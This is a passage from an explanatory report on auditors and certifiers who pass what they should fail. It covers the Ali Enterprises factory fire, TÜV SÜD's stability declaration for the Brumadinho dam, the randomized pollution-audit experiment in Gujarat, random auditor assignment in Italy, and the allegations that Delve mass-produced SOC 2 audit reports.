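A computer simulation by Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, showed how safety defects in the building kept workers from escaping in time, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. It did not address the cause of the fire. Its results depend on assumptions about smoke, crowds and doors, so it is weaker evidence than the locked doors themselves.

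Attempts to make RINA pay have failed. In September 2018 Pakistani survivors and labour groups, with European allies, complained to Italy's National Contact Point, the government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It can mediate and publish recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to pay. After months of talks RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have compensated families and obliged it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. RINA had responded to the fire with an internal review, conducted with SAAS, the body that had accredited it.

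### What TÜV SÜD declared about the dam

Mines that crush ore produce tailings, a mud of fine rock and water. Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, kept the tailings from its Córrego do Feijão mine, near the town of Brumadinho, behind a dam called B1. Twice a year, a specialist firm had to declare to Brazil's mining agency that the dam was stable, or Vale would have had to stop operating the dam. Vale used the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a Munich testing company, for these declarations.

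The danger in such a dam is liquefaction. Loose, waterlogged tailings can carry weight as long as their grains press against one another. If something disturbs them, the load shifts to the water, the grains lose friction, and the tailings flow like a liquid.

Engineers express a dam's margin against failure as a safety factor, the strength of the material divided by the stress pushing it to slide. At a factor of 1, the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's declaration rested on a factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026), so the calculated strength exceeded the stress by 9%. Nobody can measure the strength of a whole dam. Engineers estimate it from samples and probes, and if they had overestimated it by a small amount, B1 had no margin at all:

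| Calculated safety factor | Shortfall in real strength at which the dam fails |
|---|---|
| 1.09 | 8% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 33% |

A declaration of stability is either given or withheld, so a dam that barely passes gets the same declaration as one with a wide safety margin. TÜV SÜD says it sent Vale a comprehensive report along with the declaration.

The dam collapsed at 12:28 on 25 January 2019 and released about 12 million cubic metres of tailings onto homes, farmland and Vale's buildings. It killed 270 people, and some Brazilian counts give 272 because two of the victims were pregnant.

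### What the engineers knew

TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil had doubts about the dam eight months before it collapsed, according to messages translated in BBC's *Brazil dam*. On 13 May 2018, one wrote that the liquefaction studies were nearly finished "but everything points that it won't pass". Two days later, a staff member wrote that the results left them "in a very vulnerable position". On 9 November, after the September declaration, another message said that the dam had a liquefaction problem.

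The subsidiary had also reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, but its recommendations were largely ignored, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. According to the same account, the engineers found that the dam fell below the required safety factor, then switched to new, faulty calculation methods that let them approve it. TÜV SÜD insists that its declarations met Brazilian law and technical standards.

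A change of method deserves suspicion when engineers make it after the first method has given a failing result, although the new method may be better. S&P's adjustments to mortgage securities that its own model had scored badly deserved suspicion for the same reason. A useful test is whether the engineers would have applied the new method to a dam that had already passed.

According to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026), the claimants in a German lawsuit cite internal communications from May 2018 in which staff worried that TÜV SÜD would lose Vale's contracts if it refused to certify. Reuters reported in February 2019 that Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer whom the police had arrested and later released, said he had felt "pressured" by Vale employees to certify the dam. Prosecutors alleged that he had to choose between signing and losing the contract. Namba had an obvious interest in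 spreading the blame, but the May 2018 messages were written before the collapse, so they could not have been meant to excuse it.

Brasil de Fato reported that Vale was fined after an investigation found it had not told the authorities about a serious incident in June 2018, during the installation of deep drains in the dam. On 23 January 2019, two days before the collapse, staff at Vale, TÜV SÜD and a third firm exchanged emails about inconsistent readings from the dam's sensors and about five other instruments that seemed not to work.

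### TÜV SÜD's answer and the question of cause

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In a May 2026 statement reported in TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*, it said that the dam "was stable at the time of the stability declarations", that qualified engineers in Brazil had drawn up the declarations, and that the parent company in Munich took no part. It added that the authorities had found no safety problems in a November 2018 inspection. It also says that nobody has conclusively shown that its declaration caused the disaster.

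The first of these points is true in a narrow sense, since the dam stood for another four months. But people who live or work below a dam want to know whether it will withstand the next disturbance, and a small margin makes that doubtful. The November inspection is some evidence of safety if the inspectors repeated the strength calculations, but little if they only looked at the surface and the paperwork, because liquefaction can occur with almost no outward warning.

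The cause of the Brumadinho collapse is disputed. Brazil's Federal Police concluded that drilling into the dam with injected water set it off. Defence lawyers argued that this undermined the indictment, which had described liquefaction without a specific trigger. The Superior Court of Justice rejected the argument in June 2026, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. The reporting judge held that prolonged omissions and a final trigger are complementary explanations, and that the trial should settle the technical dispute. His reasoning resembles the point about arson in Karachi. Someone other than the certifier may have supplied the trigger, but engineers calculate safety margins because they cannot predict triggers.

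The claimants still have to connect the declaration to the deaths. They argue that refusing to issue it would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and warnings to residents. This is plausible, since under Brazilian law Vale could not have kept operating the dam without the declaration. It is less certain that Vale would have moved its staff out of the path of the mud in the four months before the collapse, and it might have found another certifier first.

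### The proceedings in Brazil and Germany

Brazil has charged 16 people, 11 linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD, with aggravated homicide on the basis that they accepted the risk of deaths. The two companies face only environmental charges. A court had removed Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, from the case, but the Superior Court of Justice reinstated the case against him in April 2026, as Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reported. Hearings began on 23 February 2026, with 166 witnesses listed, 141 of them for the defence. The court plans to start questioning the defendants in March 2027, more than eight years after the collapse.

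In Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives, together with the municipalities of Brumadinho and Mário Campos, are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court is applying Brazilian law, and in May 2026 it heard an expert on how to apply it. It scheduled three more days in December to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one. According to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*, one of the Brazilians testified that he had not discussed technical matters with his German colleague. The claimants' lawyer says the Brazilian staff presented their concerns to the German engineer, and that the decision to certify followed. The parent company's liability may depend on which account the judges believe.

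A court-appointed dam specialist will also assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. The judges do not expect to rule before 2027, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

The German criminal case has moved more slowly. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide, but had not charged him by 1 December 2026, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, supported the original complaint. The time limit for the case expires in January 2029. Folhapress, citing journalists from three German news organisations, reports that the prosecutors first went to TÜV SÜD's headquarters for evidence in 2024. The prosecutors blame the delay on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.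 They expect to finish by early 2027.

### Missing a hazard and signing despite one

No document shows that the inspectors at Ali Enterprises knew about locked exits. On the most charitable reading, they saw a factory that its managers had prepared for their visit. By contrast, TÜV SÜD's engineers had unfavorable results in their own calculations and left them out of their declaration.

Better detection would have helped in Karachi, where an inspector who arrived unannounced, tried every door and interviewed workers away from the premises would probably have learned more. The same measures would have been useless at Brumadinho, because the certifier already knew more than any visitor could see. Brumadinho needed someone willing to act on the calculated safety factor, either an engineer who could refuse to certify the dam without risking a contract or a regulator who received the figure and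 judged the margin for itself.

This difference also affects liability. A certifier that overlooks a hazard can argue that the client deceived it, as EY did over Wirecard. That argument is much harder to make if the certifier's own messages show it had doubts before signing. Certifiers may wrongly conclude that they should write less down.

### What a large study of factory audits found

Two disasters are too few to show which features of an audit make a false pass more likely. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill looked for such features in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). They used records of audits against codes of conduct, the rules on pay, hours, safety and child labour that international brands set for their suppliers. According to their summary, the data covered nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide.

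The study relates the number of violations in each report to who wrote it and who paid the auditors. If auditors simply recorded what was there, the makeup of the team should make no difference. The study found that it did, though each finding also has a possible innocent explanation.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced or less trained team | Fewer | Audit firms send their best people to the worst factories |
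| All-male team | Fewer | Such teams may work more often in certain countries or industries |
| Team had visited the supplier before | Fewer | The factory corrected the faults from the last visit |
| Supplier paid, not the buyer | Fewer | Suppliers with little to hide are readier to pay |

Statistical controls can weaken these explanations, but the data contain only what auditors reported, not actual factory conditions. The result for all-male teams is the hardest to explain this way, because a factory's condition seems unlikely to determine the sex of its auditors. Women make up much of the workforce in many clothing factories and may speak more freely to a woman about harassment or unpaid overtime. An earlier version of the study, *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), also found the most stringent audits among experienced and highly trained auditors and among teams that included women.

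Training probably matters because an untrained visitor can miss a hazard in plain view. It would not have helped at Brumadinho, where TÜV SÜD stresses that its engineers were well qualified. The finding on payment is more relevant there because it fits the worry about losing Vale's contracts.

Having the buyer pay does not fully solve the problem, however. KiK itself commissioned the four audits of Ali Enterprises, and by its own account the last found no fire-safety faults. A buyer gains from knowing about dangers at its suppliers, but it also wants its orders delivered on time and a report it can show to critics. Insurers that pay for private credit ratings have a similar conflict of interest.

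### Announced and repeated visits

Repeated audits give inspectors more chances to find lasting defects such as a missing staircase, but they help much less when the factory can hide the hazard. Suppose a factory locks its exits on four working days out of five and opens them whenever it expects an auditor. Announced visits would never find the doors locked, no matter how many there were. A single unannounced visit would have an 80% chance of finding them locked, and two such visits on unrelated days would have a 96% chance of finding them locked at least once. These figures assume that the inspectors can walk straight in, but in practice a guard can keep them at the gate while someone unlocks the doors.

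Returning auditors know the site and can check whether the managers kept their promises, but they have also formed relationships there, and a fault they overlooked last time is awkward to report now. Short and colleagues' finding that returning teams report fewer violations fits this concern, but it would also fit a factory that had improved. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare returning and new teams at factories that had already had the same number of audits. A still better method is a back-check, in which someone independent soon repeats the inspection unannounced, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

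## An experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditor

Gujarat, in western India, has about 5% of the country's people and 19% of its registered factory output. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a nonprofit that helped pay for the experiment. The auditors reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to inspect all of the roughly 20,000 plants it was responsible for.

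### An audit for less than it cost

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the court had required audit teams to have relevant degrees and limited them to 15 plants a year. Teams could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

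These safeguards achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) collected audit prices for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for a year's audit. Both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Taking the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

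Everyone involved considered the reports unreliable, so the board gave them only a cursory review. Industry complained that the board did not follow up on the reports, and an association of dye makers went to court to have the scheme scrapped. The judges refused and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of its office", according to TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law site.

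### The design

The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that needed an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
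| Who paid | The plant, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees flat |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% chance, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor did. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.

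In the second year, the researchers based auditors' pay on accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely readings vary. They then averaged each auditor's scores. If an auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score for that pollutant would be −0.6. A perfect match would score 0. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

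### How back-checks exposed false reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat audits at a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the comparison shows how they behaved when they expected no check.

The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of control plants as within the limit, but only 41% of the back-check readings were within it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

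Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster just under the limit. They would have if the clustering had either of two innocent causes: plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires, or the government setting the limit at a level that most plants already met.

An auditor who invents a pollution reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit. The plant passes, and the reading is less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a very low one. For some plants, auditors reported much more pollution than there was, probably because it was cheaper to write down a standard figure than to take the samples needed to document a very low one.

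Across all the pollutants, back-checks found 56% of control-group readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, about 34% of their passes were false. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit only from 44% to about 34%.

The plants, rather than the auditors, may have caused some of this gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters or run its boiler more gently for the day. Back-checks came without notice. But this would not explain why readings clustered just under the limit, or why audits sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

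### Fewer false passes

Under the new system, the pass rate in audits exceeded the rate in back-checks by about 5 percentage points, down from 29, a drop of roughly 80%. By the same calculation as before, about 8% of passes were now false. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit report. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that submitted reports and those that did not, the improvement was 19 points instead of 23.

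The new system did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, 39% of audit readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so the effect did not come from its better pay attracting more honest firms. The researchers checked this by looking at firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. The difference across all auditors was 15 points.

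The result also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on better work in both groups. The researchers also compared each audit reading with its back-check, a test that used about a twelfth as many readings. There the gap between the two groups for the same firms was less certain, with a 12% probability that one at least as large would arise by chance.

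### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, one standard deviation of organic waste was 203 milligrams per litre, so an effect of the same size there would be a cut of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and some plants were far above it.

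Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated average improvement depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before and were also far above average on other pollutants.

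The board's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters responded. When its inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board warned the plant of closure or had its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the owners of the dirtiest plants, because a plant slightly over the limit could expect only a letter.

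### What the experiment cannot settle

The study was too small to test the four changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. The researchers believe the bonus made reports more truthful, but this comparison was not randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time.

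The changes probably reinforced one another. If auditors had received a higher fee without back-checks, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, but taking real measurements cost them about 26,000 more. Back-checks would have been weaker if plants had still chosen their auditors, because plants would have kept hiring ones known to be lenient. The experiment went further than S&P's switch to charging issuers in the 1970s, which changed who paid for a rating but left issuers free to shop around.

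Back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney within days. A bank balance would be just as easy to recheck, and an engineer could recalculate a dam's safety factor. A judgement about whether managers take quality seriously would be much harder to check, since two honest auditors might disagree.

Accurate reports reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them, so the same reports might have changed nothing under a weaker regulator. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

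The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300. The estimate omits some of what plants spent on cutting pollution and takes its figures for the harm done by pollution from other sources, so it is better evidence that the reform was cheap than of the exact size of its benefit.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved three of the changes in 2012, namely random assignment, a fixed fee and independent re-checks. The court had created the audit scheme, so it had to approve the changes too, which took until 2015. The board issued the new rules on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. J-PAL, the researchers' institute, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy".

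Since March 2015, software has picked each plant's auditor at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants pay a fixed amount for the audit. But by 2019 officials were only reading the reports, and nobody was re-checking auditors' measurements on site, according to 3ie. A former official said the board had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the board lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors resisted.

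Plants in Gujarat can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but an auditor who invents readings is now less likely to be caught than in the experiment, and could still secretly take money from the plant. Some evidence suggests that the audits remained poor. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined 26 reports from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, CAG reported mismatches between the audit data and readings from inspections and automatic sensors, criticised the board for not publishing the reports, and concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme "is defeated".

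That verdict covers more than false reporting. Much of CAG's criticism concerned missing calculations of total emissions, and it did not say whether the mismatched readings were too low. The 26 plants included refineries and power stations, whereas those in the experiment were mostly textile plants. CAG's staffing figures may be more relevant, because back-checks require staff. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

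Gujarat has since tried sensors, which measure particulate matter continuously without an auditor. In Surat, the researchers randomly chose half of 344 factories with sensors to trade pollution permits, and these emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both halves had sensors, so permit trading caused the difference, not better measurement.

### Other states and the national rules

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes. A circular from Odisha's pollution board (OSPCB 2017) exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submitted a report from an auditor whom the board picked at random and paid. The plants would pay the board a yearly fee. 3ie reports that neither state carried out its plan. Neither had an existing system of outside auditors, and critics could have challenged the change in court.

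India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to a summary by TaxTMI, the rules provide for registered auditors, random allocation of audits, a ban on conflicts of interest and penalties including debarment. Under the text from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, the audits supplement government inspections rather than replace them. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says the government appointed the council in March 2026 to run the scheme for five years. In late May the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

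The ministry also changed its permit guidelines to let registered auditors visit plants and check whether they obey the law. Environmentalists fear this could give industry free rein, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and jurisdiction. Gujarat's experience also raises the questions of who will pay the auditors and whether anyone will repeat their measurements.

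### Italian towns and the rotation of auditors

Italy provides a test of random assignment alone. Mayors there chose the auditors of their towns' budgets until a 2011 law introduced a random draw. The law was part of an austerity package whose other provisions applied at once, but each town switched to the draw only when its current auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of the draw by comparing towns that had a randomly drawn auditor with towns that, in the same year, still had one chosen by the mayor, since the rest of the package applied to both.

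Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly drawn auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they collected more tax. The improvement lasted and was greatest in towns where the mayor had been most likely to influence the auditor. This is good evidence that not letting the person under audit choose the auditor can help even without the other Gujarat reforms. But the study measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so it does not show whether the auditors became more honest or only stricter.

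The gains in Italy were also larger where the auditor had more expertise. This points to a drawback of random assignment, since a town may get an auditor who knows less than the one it would have chosen. The problem would be worse for a large company, whose auditor needs time to learn the business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

Rotation, which requires companies to change auditors regularly, is a milder reform. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out. Gujarat's old system already had a rotation rule, the three-year limit, and auditors still reported falsely. Plants still chose each new auditor, so an auditor who wanted work from other plants had reason to be lenient.

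## Delve and the allegations of mass-produced security audits

In March 2026 an anonymous customer alleged that Delve, an American start-up, had used software to write audit reports for hundreds of companies, and that audit firms had signed them without real checks. Software would allow fabrication on a larger scale than in Gujarat, where auditors had to invent readings one plant at a time. Delve denies the accusation, much of which remains unproven.

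Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It sells compliance automation software, which helps companies get through security audits. Investors valued it at $300 million in July 2025, when it had just over 500 customers, according to Exame's *Startup fundada por dois ex-MIT atinge US$ 300 milhões em valuation* (2025). By March 2026 it claimed more than 1,700 customers.

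### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an auditor's report on how well a company protects the data its customers give it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm that is independent of the company may sign the report. The auditor gives an opinion, as in a financial audit, though people speak of companies being "SOC 2 certified". ISO 27001, the certificate for information security, serves a similar purpose and is more common in Europe.

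The company chooses its own controls, the security measures it says it takes, and the auditor judges them against the AICPA's criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, and a company can add any of four other sets, such as privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If a company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day, the auditor for a Type II report might pick ten people who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the date their accounts closed.

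| Part of the report | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| 1. The auditor's opinion | The auditor |
| 2. Management's statement that the report is accurate | The company, usually from the auditor's template |
| 3. A description of the company's systems and security | The company |
| 4. The controls, with the test and result for each | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results |
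| 5. Anything else the company wants to explain | The company |

A consultant or software vendor can safely help with the company's parts of the audit report. If the vendor also writes the auditor's opinion and test results, the buyer has only the word of the company and its vendor, even though an accountant signed the report.

No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large customers will not sign a contract without one. A hospital that buys scheduling software, for example, hands patient records to the supplier, and asking for a report is much cheaper than sending its own experts to inspect the supplier's servers. In June 2026 Scytale, a competitor of Delve, ran an advertising campaign about this demand. It put up billboards in New York telling start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking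 about what's actually killing deals*).

### How compliance software collects the evidence

Compliance software connects to a company's other systems, such as its cloud account, and records their settings. It can check every day whether all the databases are encrypted, which gives better evidence than an auditor checking a sample of ten. Where the software cannot read a setting, employees fill in forms or upload screenshots. The vendor also supplies ready-made policies for the company to adopt, and the auditor reviews everything through a dashboard.

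The vendor often finds the auditor too. Delve's customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. An audit firm in such a network depends on the vendor for clients, much as rating agencies depended on the banks that arranged CDOs, so refusing to sign one report could cost it far more than one fee. This makes the client-pays problem worse, because a vendor with hundreds of customers has much more power over an auditor than a small start-up does.

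### The allegations

DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), a long article on Substack, made the accusations. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who says they work for a former Delve customer and investigated with people at other customers. In December 2025 an unsigned email had told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports was open to anyone online. DeepDelver's group analysed 575 files from the leak, of which 494 were drafts of SOC 2 reports and the rest were ISO 27001 forms.

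One sentence, about software that scans employees' devices, appeared in 493 of the 494 drafts. It belongs to part 3, where the company describes its own security, so the overlap proves little about the auditors. Companies using the same template would produce it. The test results in part 4 are stronger evidence. DeepDelver says the tests and results were identical in all 259 Type II drafts in the leak. In each one, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test the same four controls.

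| Control | Why the auditor could not test it, in all 259 drafts |
|---|---|
| Handling security incidents | No incidents occurred |
| Telling staff about changes in key roles | No significant changes occurred |
| Deleting the data of departing customers | No customers left |
| Holding insurance against cyberattacks | No incidents occurred |

This is unlikely to be true of all 259 companies. Even if each had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the audit period, the chance that none lost one would be about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about 1 in 600,000. The last entry makes no sense, because an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy. All 259 drafts also repeated the same grammatical error, "because there no security incidents reported".

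Other details suggest that a program filled in a template. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had described its business. Someone had typed "g" into most fields of one row of the spreadsheet, apparently as a test, and the letter appeared in the auditor's report for that row. Another draft had the cover of one audit firm, Accorian, and the licence number of another, Accorp. According to DeepDelver, the client supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff.

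Because a draft could change before an auditor signs it, DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, and found no difference except Accorp's digital signature. The article claims the same for every other company in the spreadsheet but shows only these two examples. If the claim holds generally, it is the most damaging part of the evidence, because it means the auditors' work did not change the text.

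DeepDelver also accuses Delve of supplying records of things that never happened. Delve's form for board meetings came with minutes already written, covering budgets, risks and hiring, so the client needed to add little more than names and dates. DeepDelver's employer used the form to record a meeting that never took place. More seriously, DeepDelver claims that Delve marked employees as having completed training and background checks when they had done neither. A client that accepts a template shares responsibility for the result, but if Delve filled in the records itself, it was responsible for the false entries.

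DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. The article calls both firms "certification mills" that operate from India behind American addresses. DeepDelver also says a Gradient director offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total. That price is better evidence of bad work than the firms' location, which means little because large accounting firms also employ staff in India.

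According to the same account, Delve cut its own price from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales call. For $6,000, it promised SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if the testers had received the whole $6,000, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors. DeepDelver says the test never happened and that Delve told the company an automated scan was enough. Audits in Gujarat also sold for less than the measurements cost.

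In one case in the article, Prescient Assurance, which DeepDelver regards as a serious firm, audited the software company Lovable and wrote tests specific to it. Lovable's report still contained Delve's standard description, including security measures that Prescient had not tested, and the evidence included the usual board minutes. DeepDelver assumes that Delve misled Prescient. An honest auditor who sees only one client's minutes cannot tell that hundreds of other companies have the same ones.

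### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published within days of the allegations, states that the company does not issue audit reports. It says that Delve's software organises the evidence, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and alone decide on the final opinion. It describes the audit firms in Delve's network as established and says that other compliance platforms use them too.

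Delve argued that identical text was natural across reports because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It said its report templates came from the auditors, and that the board minutes and policies were starting points that customers were responsible for reviewing and correcting. Delve also rejected the claim that only 14 of its connections to other software were real, saying that more than 120 were.

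The defence explains the list of controls and much of the description in part 3 well. It explains the test results less well, because a common standard can explain why 259 auditors' reports cover the same questions, but not why they all record that no customer left. Delve did not say in this reply whether its drafts contained opinions and results before an auditor had seen the evidence. By its own account, customers edited a draft report before the auditors tested the controls.

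Delve's tone changed in April, when Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped all automation that interacted with audits. It offered every active customer a free new audit and a penetration test. It had also promised to label its templates more clearly and to let customers talk to their auditors directly.

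Along with the apology, Kaushik said the evidence pointed to a cyberattack in which someone bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. As an example, he noted that DeepDelver dismissed Delve's AI while admitting that it had answered 70% of a customer's security questionnaire. But DeepDelver had complained that many of those answers were false.

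### What is established

When Delve alleged theft, Kaushik acknowledged that the spreadsheet was Delve's own. In a December email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, he had said that human error made the document public and that it contained links to draft audit reports. Both accounts may be true, since someone could have copied a file that was left open. Even if the data were stolen illegally, that has no bearing on who wrote the auditors' conclusions.

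The evidence of repeated text is also fairly strong, because DeepDelver published the files and search phrases and anyone can repeat the counts. According to DeepDelver, Delve claimed after the December leak that "no two audit reports are the same", but in its March reply it accepted that reports overlap in structure and language and argued that this was normal. Delve also announced that it would halt automation in audits and remove substandard auditors. These changes are consistent with some of the criticism, since they suggest it had used both. But Delve did not name the firms or admit fraud, and a company in trouble may cut ties with a sound auditor to reassure its customers.

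The claim that the auditors did not examine the evidence is still an allegation. An auditor could in principle have checked each client, found every control in order and kept the standard wording. But DeepDelver says his or her employer's report recorded daily backups and independent board members when the company had neither. That would be a false pass, but outsiders cannot check it because the company is anonymous. DeepDelver also has reasons to blame Delve, having helped to adopt the invented records and kept quiet when customers received false answers.

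The leaked drafts also do not show that Delve's clients had poor security. Scape, one of those clients, states in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and work independently of Delve. That may well be right, but a buyer who relied on a report that nobody had checked would have no way to tell Scape from a company with no controls.

### What followed

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in the weeks after the article appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several well-known clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to competitors. These decisions show a loss of confidence, but they don't show that the accusations are true, because investors and customers can leave over bad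 publicity alone.

Some websites mention a class action against Delve, but this is unconfirmed. No official inquiry has been confirmed either, nor has any finding by a regulator or professional body against Accorp or Gradient. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability. DeepDelver similarly tells fellow customers that they remain responsible for what they told their own clients.

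### What peer review would catch

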